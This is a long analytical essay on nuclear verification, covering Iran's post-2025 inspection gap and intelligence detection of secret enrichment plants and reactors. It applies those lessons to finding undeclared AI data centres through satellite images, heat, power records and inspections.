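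The attacks made Iran's centrifuges harder to count. Before June 2025, inspectors at least knew how many were installed. If Iran now says that a certain number were crushed under Natanz, someone would have to dig them out to check, and fragments are harder to count than whole machines.

In *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, Schiff (2026) writes that a reconstruction would start with Iran declaring what it had made and moved since 2021. Inspectors would then count and tag the surviving parts and the machines that make them, check purchases of components and raw materials, and interview staff. Purchase records might set an upper limit on production, since Iran could not have made more rotors than it had material for. But Schiff expects gaps to remain even if Iran cooperates fully. The attacks probably destroyed some records, Israel has killed scientists who knew the programme's history,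 and secrecy within the programme meant that few people knew all of it.

The uranium is a more manageable problem because inspectors have a starting figure. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attack began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. If they could weigh what is left, they would know how much was missing, much as they noticed the missing gas in the Kalaye Electric case. Even then, Iran could say that the rest was destroyed or buried, and inspectors might have no way to check that claim.

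### How the attacks affected inspections

The inspectors left because it was not safe to stay. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which says a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances. The two sides met in Cairo in September 2025 and agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding information. Iran's foreign minister blamed the resolution. But the IAEA had already reported on 12 November that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

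In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The argument has some merit, because Trump has publicly promised to bomb Iranian nuclear sites, and an inspection report on a surviving plant would help anyone choosing targets. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and it wants assurances that what it tells the IAEA will stay confidential.

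But safety does not fully explain the lack of inspections. Besides the reactor units at Bushehr, Iran has ten declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Inspectors had no access to any of them during the reporting period, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report. They did inspect Bushehr that same month, although attacks in the spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran can evidently arrange a visit under difficult conditions when it wants to. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites either.

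Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). His argument is reasonable for the uranium, which inspectors were still checking until the attack, but not for the centrifuge records, because Iran cut off that monitoring more than four years earlier.

The attacks also made it riskier for Iran to declare anything. Iran announced a new plant, inspectors arranged to see it, and the bombing began on the day they were due to visit. Nothing published suggests that the announcement caused the attack, which also hit plants that had been known for years, but any Iranian official deciding whether to report the next plant will remember the sequence. A government would withhold a plant's location if it wanted to build weapons there in secret, but also if it expected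 to be bombed again. Refusing to say where a declared plant is has therefore become much weaker evidence of bad intentions than it would have been before the attack.

The bombing left Iran with much less enrichment capacity, but it also left outsiders less able to find whatever Iran has kept or rebuilds. In November 2025 Albright and colleagues judged that Iran could not enrich uranium or make centrifuges in any significant quantity. Foreign intelligence services had clearly penetrated the programme and might detect an attempt to rebuild it. But Rodgers reports that Iran arrested more than 700 people accused of spying for Israel within days of the attack, which will make new informants harder to recruit. Iran Watch thinks any future weapons work is now more likely than ever to take place at secret sites.

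## How long the sites stayed hidden and what intelligence missed

If Iran builds another enrichment plant in secret, foreign intelligence services will have to find it without help from inspectors. Both Natanz and Fordow became public before Iran had enriched any uranium there, so the services' record looks good at first. The table gives the main dates and the intervals between them, with ranges where accounts differ.

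| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began | Around 2000 | Tunnel: about 2002. Enrichment plant: between June 2006 and June 2007, judging by satellite images, or the second half of 2007, according to Iran |
| First suspicion | About the end of 2001 | Between 2004 and early 2007, depending on the official |
| High confidence | No date published | Between 2008 and spring 2009 |
| IAEA told | By the United States: reportedly May or June 2002. By Iran: February 2003 | By Iran: 21 September 2009. By three governments: probably 24 September 2009 |
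| Public disclosure | 14 August 2002 | 25 September 2009 |
| First operation | Pilot plant: tests planned for June 2003. Main plant: February 2007 | December 2011 |
| **Construction to disclosure** | 1½ to 2½ years | Tunnel: about 7 years. Plant: 2¼ to 3¼ years, or about 2 on Iran's dates |
| **Suspicion to disclosure** | About 8 months | 2½ to 5½ years |
| **High confidence to telling the IAEA** | Unknown | 4 to 20 months |
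| **Disclosure to first operation** | Pilot plant: about 10 months. Main plant: 4½ years | 2¼ years |

The early Natanz dates are uncertain. The NCRI is the only source for when digging began, and unnamed officials cited by Hibbs are the only source for when suspicion first arose.

American analysts suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz, but at Fordow they started with a tunnel that seemed worth watching. Brannan told Inter Press Service that the Iranian military had "hundreds of these around Iran". The intelligence services were probably already watching the mountain when Iran began to build the plant inside it, and they then took up to three years to be sure what it was.

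### How much warning there was

The 4½ years at Natanz exaggerate how early the discovery came. Iran suspended enrichment, with interruptions, from late 2003 until January 2006. It restarted tests at the pilot plant the next month and started up the main plant a year later, according to IAEA (2010). Iran had originally planned to begin installing centrifuges in the main plant in early 2005, about 2½ years after the NCRI's press conference. The plant's exposure led to the diplomacy that produced the suspension, but nobody could have counted on that extra time in 2002.

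American intelligence agencies judged that Iran could not start enriching at Fordow before 2010, which ruled out enrichment for only a little over three months after the announcement. They also thought the plant could make roughly one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium a year, according to the U.S. government's Q&A. In the worst case, Iran would have had enough for a bomb about 15 months after the announcement, or sooner if it used low-enriched uranium from Natanz. That case was unrealistic, because inspectors found no centrifuges in the plant that October, but the margin was still much shorter than 2¼ years.

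The world had warning of Fordow largely because Iran was slow to build it. The Al Ghadir papers, from the secret weapons project that apparently began the Fordow tunnel, gave March 2004 as the completion date. On that schedule, the plant would have been finished about two years before the CIA noticed the missile battery on the mountain, and 5½ years before the announcement. Iran probably could not have met the date, since in February 2003 it had only about 160 centrifuges connected at Natanz.

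Exposing Natanz may have caused some of that delay. American agencies later judged that Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003 mainly because of international pressure after its undeclared work was exposed. If they were right, publicity about one plant helped stop work on another that nobody had found. Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, suggested instead that the American invasion of Iraq had frightened Iran's leaders into halting the programme.

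The claim that both plants became public before they enriched uranium also leaves out the Kalaye Electric workshop, where Iran was testing centrifuges with uranium more than three years before the NCRI publicised the workshop.

### The 2007 estimate

In December 2007 the US government published the main judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by its intelligence agencies. The published document, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), opens by stating with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. A footnote defines the programme as weapon design plus covert uranium conversion and enrichment, and excludes Iran's "declared civil work".

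The judgment that matters most for Fordow comes later in the estimate, where the agencies wrote that Iran's covert enrichment efforts had "probably" stopped in 2003 and "probably" had not resumed through at least mid-2007. In the estimate, "probably" means only "more likely than not". The agencies gave confidence levels for many of their judgments, but not for this one. In the same paragraph, they said that Iran would probably use a secret plant, rather than a declared one, to make uranium for a bomb. They therefore expected a plant like Fordow but thought that Iran was probably not working on one yet.

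By the time of the 2009 announcement, this looked like a mistake. Two former senior American officials, speaking anonymously, told the Washington Post that Fordow had undermined the assumption that Iran had given up plans to enrich in secret. One said it had "changed a lot of people's thinking", especially about secret military enrichment, according to the International Reporting Project article.

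The intelligence agencies disagreed. In the Q&A prepared for the announcement, they wrote that the information on Fordow did not "in and of itself" contradict the 2007 assessment, and that they still believed Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. They did not explain why, but there are two possible arguments.

One is that Fordow was not part of a weapons programme. The agencies thought that Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation was responsible for the plant, even though it was on a military base. But the footnote exempts only declared civil work, and Iran had not declared Fordow in 2007, so the plant counted as part of the weapons programme under the estimate's definition, whoever ran it.

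The other argument is that if Iran began the plant in the second half of 2007, as it says, the judgment was correct when the agencies made it. The US government could hardly use this defence, because one of its officials was telling reporters that construction had begun before the end of March 2007. That earlier date strengthened the legal case against Iran but made the estimate harder to defend.

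Given the satellite images, the judgment about covert enrichment was probably wrong, though by a year at most. Fordow is much weaker evidence on whether Iran had stopped designing weapons.

The agencies made the error despite careful drafting, which Gregory Treverton of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, describes in a case study published by the CIA (Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*). The agencies had tightened their procedures after the disastrous 2002 estimate on Iraq. The Iran estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes, and an annex considered other explanations for the newest information, including Iranian disinformation. Treverton writes that the agencies never retracted the main findings and that senior officials repeated them until early 2012. However, the later statements he quotes address whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, not secret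 enrichment.

Intelligence agencies were also slow to learn that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work. In 2005 they had "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The information that changed their minds began to arrive in the first half of 2007, more than three years after the halt. Treverton adds that the National Intelligence Council, which produces these estimates, was not sure it would quickly notice if Iran restarted the work.

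### What stayed unknown until 2018

Western intelligence apparently learned only from the archive seized in 2018 that Fordow originated in the weapons programme. This was about 16 years after work on the tunnel began and more than eight years after inspectors first visited the site. Albright and colleagues qualify this claim with "as far as we can determine", and a service might have known earlier and kept quiet.

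The 2007 estimate refers to "a growing amount of intelligence" that Iran had worked on covert enrichment before the halt. Some analysts may have had evidence of the project while others were looking at pictures of the tunnel, without either group realising that the tunnel was part of the project.

As with Fordow, the IAEA took a long time to explain three other Iranian sites. In May 2025 it concluded that they had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. This formal finding came about two decades after the programme ended, but the agency had already suspected the sites for years.

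### A reactor in Syria

Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American officials found it. By 2003 they thought that contacts between Syria and North Korea were probably nuclear, but did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received information pointing to a region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building, already complete on the outside.

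Syria hid the usual signs of a reactor, which should be easier to recognise than a centrifuge plant because of the heat it produces. Thin outer walls and a false roof disguised the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Pipes brought river water to an underground tank, so no cooling system was visible, and no power lines left the site. An official said it was "hard to figure out" from the picture what the building was for.

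In the spring of 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images, then used the interior pictures to identify the reactor vessel and the tubes for its control rods. The officials did not say who took the photographs.

It therefore took four or five years to find the building and about six to identify it. By early August 2007 the outside work was finished, and the officials thought the reactor could have started at any time, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing first. The earliest possible start was about four months after firm identification, a much shorter gap than at Fordow. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September.

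The briefing is one government's account, given partly to pressure Syria, North Korea and Iran. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but demolished and buried the ruins. The IAEA later concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

### A centrifuge hall in North Korea

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials showed three visitors from Stanford University a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site. Engineers there said the hall held 2,000 machines with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, which is more than Iran Watch's high estimate for Fordow. They said construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit. One of the visitors, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, had been inside the building in February 2008, when it held equipment for making reactor fuel (Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's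 Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*).

North Korea had announced the year before that its enrichment experiments were succeeding, so the existence of a programme was expected, but its scale was surprising. Hecker had expected a "couple of dozen" centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. The building and its new blue roof were visible to satellites, but Hecker wrote that the plant had gone "undetected in the middle of" the site. An intelligence service may have known more than Hecker did, though none is on record as having found the plant.

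If the engineers told the truth, North Korea built the plant in 19 months, less time than it took to identify Fordow. Hecker was surprised that anyone could get so many centrifuges working so quickly. The plant may not have been fully running, which he could not check. Or North Korea may have already practised somewhere else, in which case outsiders had missed an earlier site too.

They have since become better at recognising such buildings. CSIS reports that in June 2025 the IAEA said a new building under construction at Yongbyon had dimensions and features like those of a known enrichment plant at Kangson. A year later North Korean state media published a picture of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at a newly opened plant. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) notes that the state media did not give the plant's location, so it could be the building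 the IAEA had described or a different one.

### Counting only the sites that were found

Without Hecker's visit, the hall at Yongbyon might not have appeared in any list of hidden plants for years. This is the difficulty with treating Natanz and Fordow as evidence that intelligence services usually succeed. A detection rate is

sites found ÷ (sites found + sites never found)

and nobody outside the country concerned knows the last number. If Natanz and Fordow were Iran's only secret plants, the rate is 100 percent. One undiscovered plant would lower it to 67 percent, and two would lower it to 50.

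Two cases would be too few to show how often intelligence services find secret plants, even if they were a fair sample. Services that find only half of all secret plants would still have a one in four chance of finding any given two.

The intervals are biased for the same reason. A table of sites found within ten years leaves out any site that stays hidden for 25, so the average time to discovery looks shorter than it is. The average can also look too long, because intelligence services do not announce everything they find. If the NCRI had said nothing in 2002, the United States might have kept its own discovery of Natanz secret for some time.

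In 2009, Western services did not know where Fordow was supposed to get its uranium gas, and an intelligence official told the Washington Post that another secret facility "almost certainly" existed. Nobody has publicly identified one since, but that settles little, because the facility may still be hidden or may never have existed.

In November 2009 the IAEA said that Iran's declaration of Fordow had made it less confident that Iran was building no other nuclear facilities. This was reasonable, because although the discovery showed that foreign services could find a plant in a mountain, it also showed that Iran was willing to build a second plant in secret after the first had caused it so much trouble.

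Countries that later open up provide better evidence, because they reveal the sites everyone missed as well as the ones that were found. Mauricio Baker of Stanford University notes that Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya all revealed secret nuclear work to some extent after their leaders or their interests changed (Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a review of how well arms control inspections have worked).

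Baker also gives a reason to think that few large secrets remain. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and a secret weapon provides little of either. But this applies mainly to finished weapons, since a government that wants an enrichment plant in reserve has good reason to keep it secret. Even among the ten states that Baker counts as having acquired weapons, Israel and South Africa did not announce theirs quickly.

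### How far the IAEA depends on intelligence services

Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are the IAEA's main means of locating undeclared facilities and that nothing could replace them. He looked at the four states where the agency had investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of such tips. In Iraq, the agency was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four states.

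Experts whom Baker quotes, including Leonard Spector of the Carnegie Endowment, agree that intelligence is important. It matters because governments can recruit spies, intercept messages and track equipment purchases, while the IAEA has no comparable way to search a country.

The count is small, and its classification of Iran depends partly on evidence, mostly from anonymous sources, that the Americans told the IAEA about Natanz before the NCRI's press conference. Kalaye Electric fits the pattern less well, because the tip probably came from the exiles and inspectors did much of the important work.

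Inspectors did something similar in North Korea in the early 1990s, when they found that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. They then knew the declaration was incomplete, but they needed American information to know which undeclared sites to ask about.

Intelligence services also need the IAEA, because a more neutral body has to check their claims. Baker points out that an accusation based only on one government's secret information would lack credibility. He found no major known failure where a state had an Additional Protocol in force, but he also found almost no state that had tried to cheat under one. Most of his cases come from the weaker basic agreements, so they may understate what the IAEA can do with wider access.

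After someone leaked a graph from the Iran investigation to the Associated Press in 2012, a Carnegie Endowment article warned that the agency could badly damage its credibility by using poorly checked outside information. The article also noted that most outside information comes from open sources rather than governments. The agency therefore depends less on intelligence services for its general picture of a country, though it may still depend on them to locate a hidden plant.

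No later review seems to have repeated Baker's count, but the IAEA's annual figures suggest that the task has not become easier. For 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol for undeclared nuclear activity. It had 61 unfinished evaluations for 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An unfinished evaluation does not imply wrongdoing, and most of these states have probably hidden nothing.

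## Finding a hidden AI data centre by its buildings, heat and power use

The IAEA depends on tips to find secret enrichment plants partly because the plants can be small and give off little heat. A large AI data centre occupies a big site and gives off a lot of heat, so inspectors could rely more on satellite images and electricity records to find one.

States may one day agree to limit large-scale AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs. The two governments distrust each other, so each would want assurance that the other had declared all its data centres. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they check that a declaration is complete.

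### Three thousand centrifuges and a hundred thousand chips

At the rate Habib estimated for a small plant, the 3,000 centrifuges Iran planned for Fordow would draw roughly 600 kilowatts. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) bases its calculation on Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. Each chip uses about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server around it, and cooling adds about 60 percent, so a group of 2,048 draws about 3.3 megawatts. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would draw about 160 megawatts, some 270 times as much as the centrifuges. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, about four times the rated output of the reactor Iran planned at Arak.

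| | 3,000 centrifuges | 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 0.6 megawatts | About 160 megawatts |
| Floor area | 1,500 to 3,000 square metres | At least 25,000 square metres |
| Heat per square metre | 200 to 400 watts | Up to 6,400 watts |
| Building time | 19 months for a hall of 2,000 machines at Yongbyon, according to its engineers; longer at Fordow | Usually 18 to 30 months |

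The lower centrifuge area comes from Habib, and the higher one from the one square metre per machine that Albright and Hinderstein allowed at Natanz. The area for the chips is five times Parshall's minimum for a 20,000-chip site. Real data centres can be much more spread out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a 100-megawatt site in the United Arab Emirates with a planned footprint of 100,000 square metres. Its power density would be 1,000 watts per square metre, still well above a centrifuge plant's. The usual building time comes from the same source.

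A data centre packed as tightly as Parshall assumes gives off nearly as much heat per square metre as the old gaseous-diffusion plants, which gave off 10,000 watts. Centrifuges made enrichment much easier to hide because they needed much less power. AI computing has had no comparable change so far, though newer chips use less power for the same work.

The figure of 160 megawatts depends on which chips the data centre uses. Analysts often measure a site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its computing speed. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps AI data centres, estimates that the largest one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment and the speed of about 1.5 million H100s. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 85 megawatts before cooling. Huawei's chips at a site in China need about 210 megawatts for the same computing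 speed. Either way, a data centre of this size uses well over a hundred times as much power as the centrifuges.

The comparison also depends on how many chips a site needs before it matters. Fordow's 600 kilowatts would run about 370 H100s. On Parshall's assumptions, these could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in two years of continuous use. The most powerful AI models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of ways to check such agreements. So a site that used no more power than Fordow could in principle have trained one of the leading models of 2024, though very slowly. Enforcing a limit low enough to prevent that would require searching for buildings as inconspicuous as a small centrifuge plant.

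Analysts would have no more time to find a large data centre than an enrichment plant, because data centres do not take longer to build. Western services took up to three years to be sure about Fordow, and a data centre could be running in that time. But a data centre should be quicker to identify, because much of its important equipment is outside.

### What satellite images show

A Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much analysts can follow from above. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to 8 October 2023. By 11 June 2025, 20 months later, the first building was running, with about 42 megawatts of computing equipment. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts and the speed of about 81,000 H100s.

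Epoch's analysts worked out when each building had started operating, partly from coloured marks that the moving fans left in the images. They also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for parked cars. These are much better signs of activity than anything visible at Pickaxe Mountain. But work at Horinger began with an official ceremony, so nobody had to search for the site.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the building can get rid of, and from that how much power its computers use. If they can also estimate the type of chip, they can work out roughly how many there are.

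The method works well when analysts identify the equipment correctly. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure. Epoch thinks 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some existing designs have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although Epoch expects these to become less practical as chips use more power.

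No one could make a comparable estimate from images of Fordow, and images of Natanz allowed one only if they were taken before Iran buried the halls. A data centre's cooling equipment, by contrast, normally stays visible while the site operates.

Epoch's coverage has grown quickly:

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | 15 percent |
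| September 2026 | 86 | 44 percent |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46 percent |

The first row takes the number of sites from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* and the share from 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The September figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

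The 46 percent figure does not measure the chance of finding a hidden data centre. Epoch lists the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so it has not tried to include many of the missing sites. The owners of most sites on the list also made no effort to hide them. Epoch relies heavily on press releases and permits, which a government hiding a data centre would not publish.

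Most of Epoch's discoveries also begin with something like a tip, from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media. One report placed several Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, without giving an address. Epoch's analysts searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The Institute for Science and International Security found Natanz in much the same way in 2002, working from a road, a village and a distance. Epoch's analysts had the advantage of already knowing what Amazon's buildings looked like.

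Epoch sometimes finds a site without a lead. While studying a Meta data centre in Ohio, its analysts noticed new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. This suggests that a trained analyst can recognise a large data centre by sight, but Epoch's analysts were looking at a business park where data centres were likely.

The Federation of American Scientists' study, which tracked the Emirati site at Ajman through free and commercial images, draws a similar distinction. In May 2024, five months before the developer Khazna announced the project, the images showed only some storage units and two fenced construction yards, from which nobody could have identified a future data centre. By October 2024 the outline of the site was visible even in free images with 10-metre resolution.

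The images also exposed an inaccurate claim. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. A picture from earlier that month shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna had first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but in its April update it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Analysts could test the claim about the steel because it was dated and they knew where to look, as was also true when an Iranian spokesman said that Natanz was not underground.

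The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction at known sites than for "identifying data centers from scratch". Its author had worked on Epoch's database, so the two sources are not fully independent. But that experience makes the caution more convincing, since the author knew the method well and had no obvious reason to understate what it could do.

### Where detection becomes difficult

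In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that it recognised every data centre in his sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts. It missed four, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. These were the only sites in the sample below 10 megawatts, so the limit for recognition could be anywhere between 3.2 megawatts and the capacity of the smallest site the program recognised.

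A program that searches a whole country would also have to avoid false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce about 5,900 false leads, far more than the number of large data centres in the world.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider 10 megawatts a plausible dividing line because a site of that size holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents and needs cooling towers or large chillers, but can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Heavy cooling equipment is unusual beside a fairly small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

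At a tenth of that size, a data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At a hundredth, with about 100 H100-equivalents, the computers fit in a 12-metre container and the cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures show the same equipment, and they need permission to fly over the country.

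Infrared cameras, which Wasil and colleagues called "particularly promising" in 2024, could add information about heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day, because the chips and cooling run constantly. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such images would probably show useful signs of a data centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study, which leaves testing them to later work.

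How much the 10-megawatt line matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Proposals often limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with absolute limits: two at 10²⁷ calculations, one at 10²⁵, and one, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at 10²⁴. The next table uses Parshall's assumptions to show how large a single site would have to be to reach each limit in two years.

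| Calculations in training | H100 chips needed | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | About 20,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | About 2,000 | 3.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | About 200 | 320 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ | About 20 | 32 kilowatts |

Satellites therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a single site large enough to break the highest limit in two years, but they would be of little use in enforcing the lower limits. Algorithms also keep improving, so developers need fewer calculations to reach a given level of ability. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that an agreement would have to lower its limit over time, and that finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

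All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if someone made a determined effort to hide one, nobody could rule out a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They say this range is very uncertain, because there is little public research and intelligence agencies may be able to do more than outsiders. Syria's reactor, like a data centre, had to get rid of a large amount of heat, and American officials still took about six years to identify it.

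### Electricity records

Parshall looked for much smaller sites, with 16 to 2,048 chips, using data on American electricity use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require owners to register clusters of roughly 16 H100s or more. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, which is as much as 20 American homes and nearly 400 times less than the 10-megawatt line.

A cluster of this size stands out in electricity records because it runs day and night. Most businesses use far more power during the day, so they average only about half their peak. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six averaged above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. Inspectors could visit every building with such a steady load.

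Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as 16 chips with cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, located the theft by comparing the power it sent down local lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded. It eventually cut the losses by more than 80 percent.

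A utility without access to each customer's meter may still notice a cluster by measuring the total load on the local line. When a 26-kilowatt load switches on, that total rises by 26 kilowatts. At a substation carrying about 1 megawatt, normal daytime changes are larger than this, but at night the rise is seven or eight times the usual variation.

The main limitation is the need for honest data. Parshall's conclusion applies to a government that polices companies on its own territory and trusts its own meters. He also sets aside sites that produce their own electricity. In a case like Iran's, the government hiding the site would also control the electricity records. Foreign intelligence services reportedly learned how much power Fordow would use, but only after they had found the site.

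A foreign government can use satellites without permission, but they work best on large sites. Electricity records can reveal small sites, but outsiders usually need the suspected state to provide those records. The hardest case for both methods is therefore a state hiding a small site from other states.

### Who uses the computers, and for what

Finding a data centre does not show that anyone has broken an agreement. The state might already have declared the building, or might be using it for work that the agreement allows. Epoch AI often knows where a site is, who owns it and roughly how much power it has, but not who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, lists Google as the owner and gives the site's computing capacity as equal to about 199,000 H100 chips. It names Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks this as "speculative". AI companies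 often rent chips from other firms and keep the arrangements secret.

Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips or ordinary computers. That may be too pessimistic for very large sites, because AI chips concentrate so much heat in one place that the cooling equipment is a useful clue. At Horinger, Epoch concluded that two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI work and that the third did not. Cooling equipment isn't proof, however, and Epoch also used Huawei's own statements and information about which chips were available.

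Pictures taken during construction can help, as they did at Natanz. Before the roof covers the foundations, they may show where the rows of computer racks will go, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study. This could improve an estimate of how many chips the building will hold, but it would not reveal what the owner plans to do with them.

Fordow became easier to interpret as Iran installed equipment that made sense only for centrifuges. A data centre's use may remain unclear even after it is complete, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for millions of customers, and the building looks the same from outside. Waiting for clearer images, as the three governments did with Fordow, would help to establish that a site was an AI data centre but not what it was being used for.

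Inspectors would need access to the site, or information from inside it, to learn what its computers were doing. A power meter might help at a site they already knew about, since tests on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) could distinguish training models from running finished ones.

An agreement could simplify the problem by requiring states to declare every large data centre, whatever its use. Any undeclared site would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what its chips had been used for. States would have to declare a site as soon as they decided to build it, as the revised Code 3.1 requires for nuclear facilities.

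### What a correct address is worth

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The number of inspections needed depends on how far other evidence can narrow the search.

Suppose that images and electricity records have produced a list of 1,000 possible sites, and that 10 of them contain hidden data centres. Inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a data centre when they visit one. The chance that the first visit finds nothing is 990 in 1,000. If it does find nothing, the chance for the second is 989 in 999, and so on. The chance that n visits all find nothing is

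(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × (991 − n)/(1001 − n)

Inspectors need about 260 random inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten sites. If they have the correct coordinates of one site, they need only one visit.

The advantage is greater when there are fewer sites to find. With only one hidden site among the 1,000, inspectors would need 950 random visits for a 95 percent chance of finding it. With ten hidden sites, they would need 995 visits for the same chance of finding them all. If they overlooked half the hidden data centres they visited, they would need about 520 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding even one of the ten.

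In a similar calculation for the whole United States, Parshall estimates that about 235,000 places could house a hidden 16-chip cluster, and that a developer would need about 130 such clusters to perform 10²⁶ calculations in two years. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with fewer than 3,000 random visits a year, which is realistic, since the American workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. For 10²⁵ calculations, the developer would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

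An international agency could not work on that scale in a country that did not want it there. The IAEA spent nearly six months getting permission to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a single workshop whose address it already knew. If each visit has to be negotiated, a search that needs 260 visits may never happen, even where a search that needs only one would.

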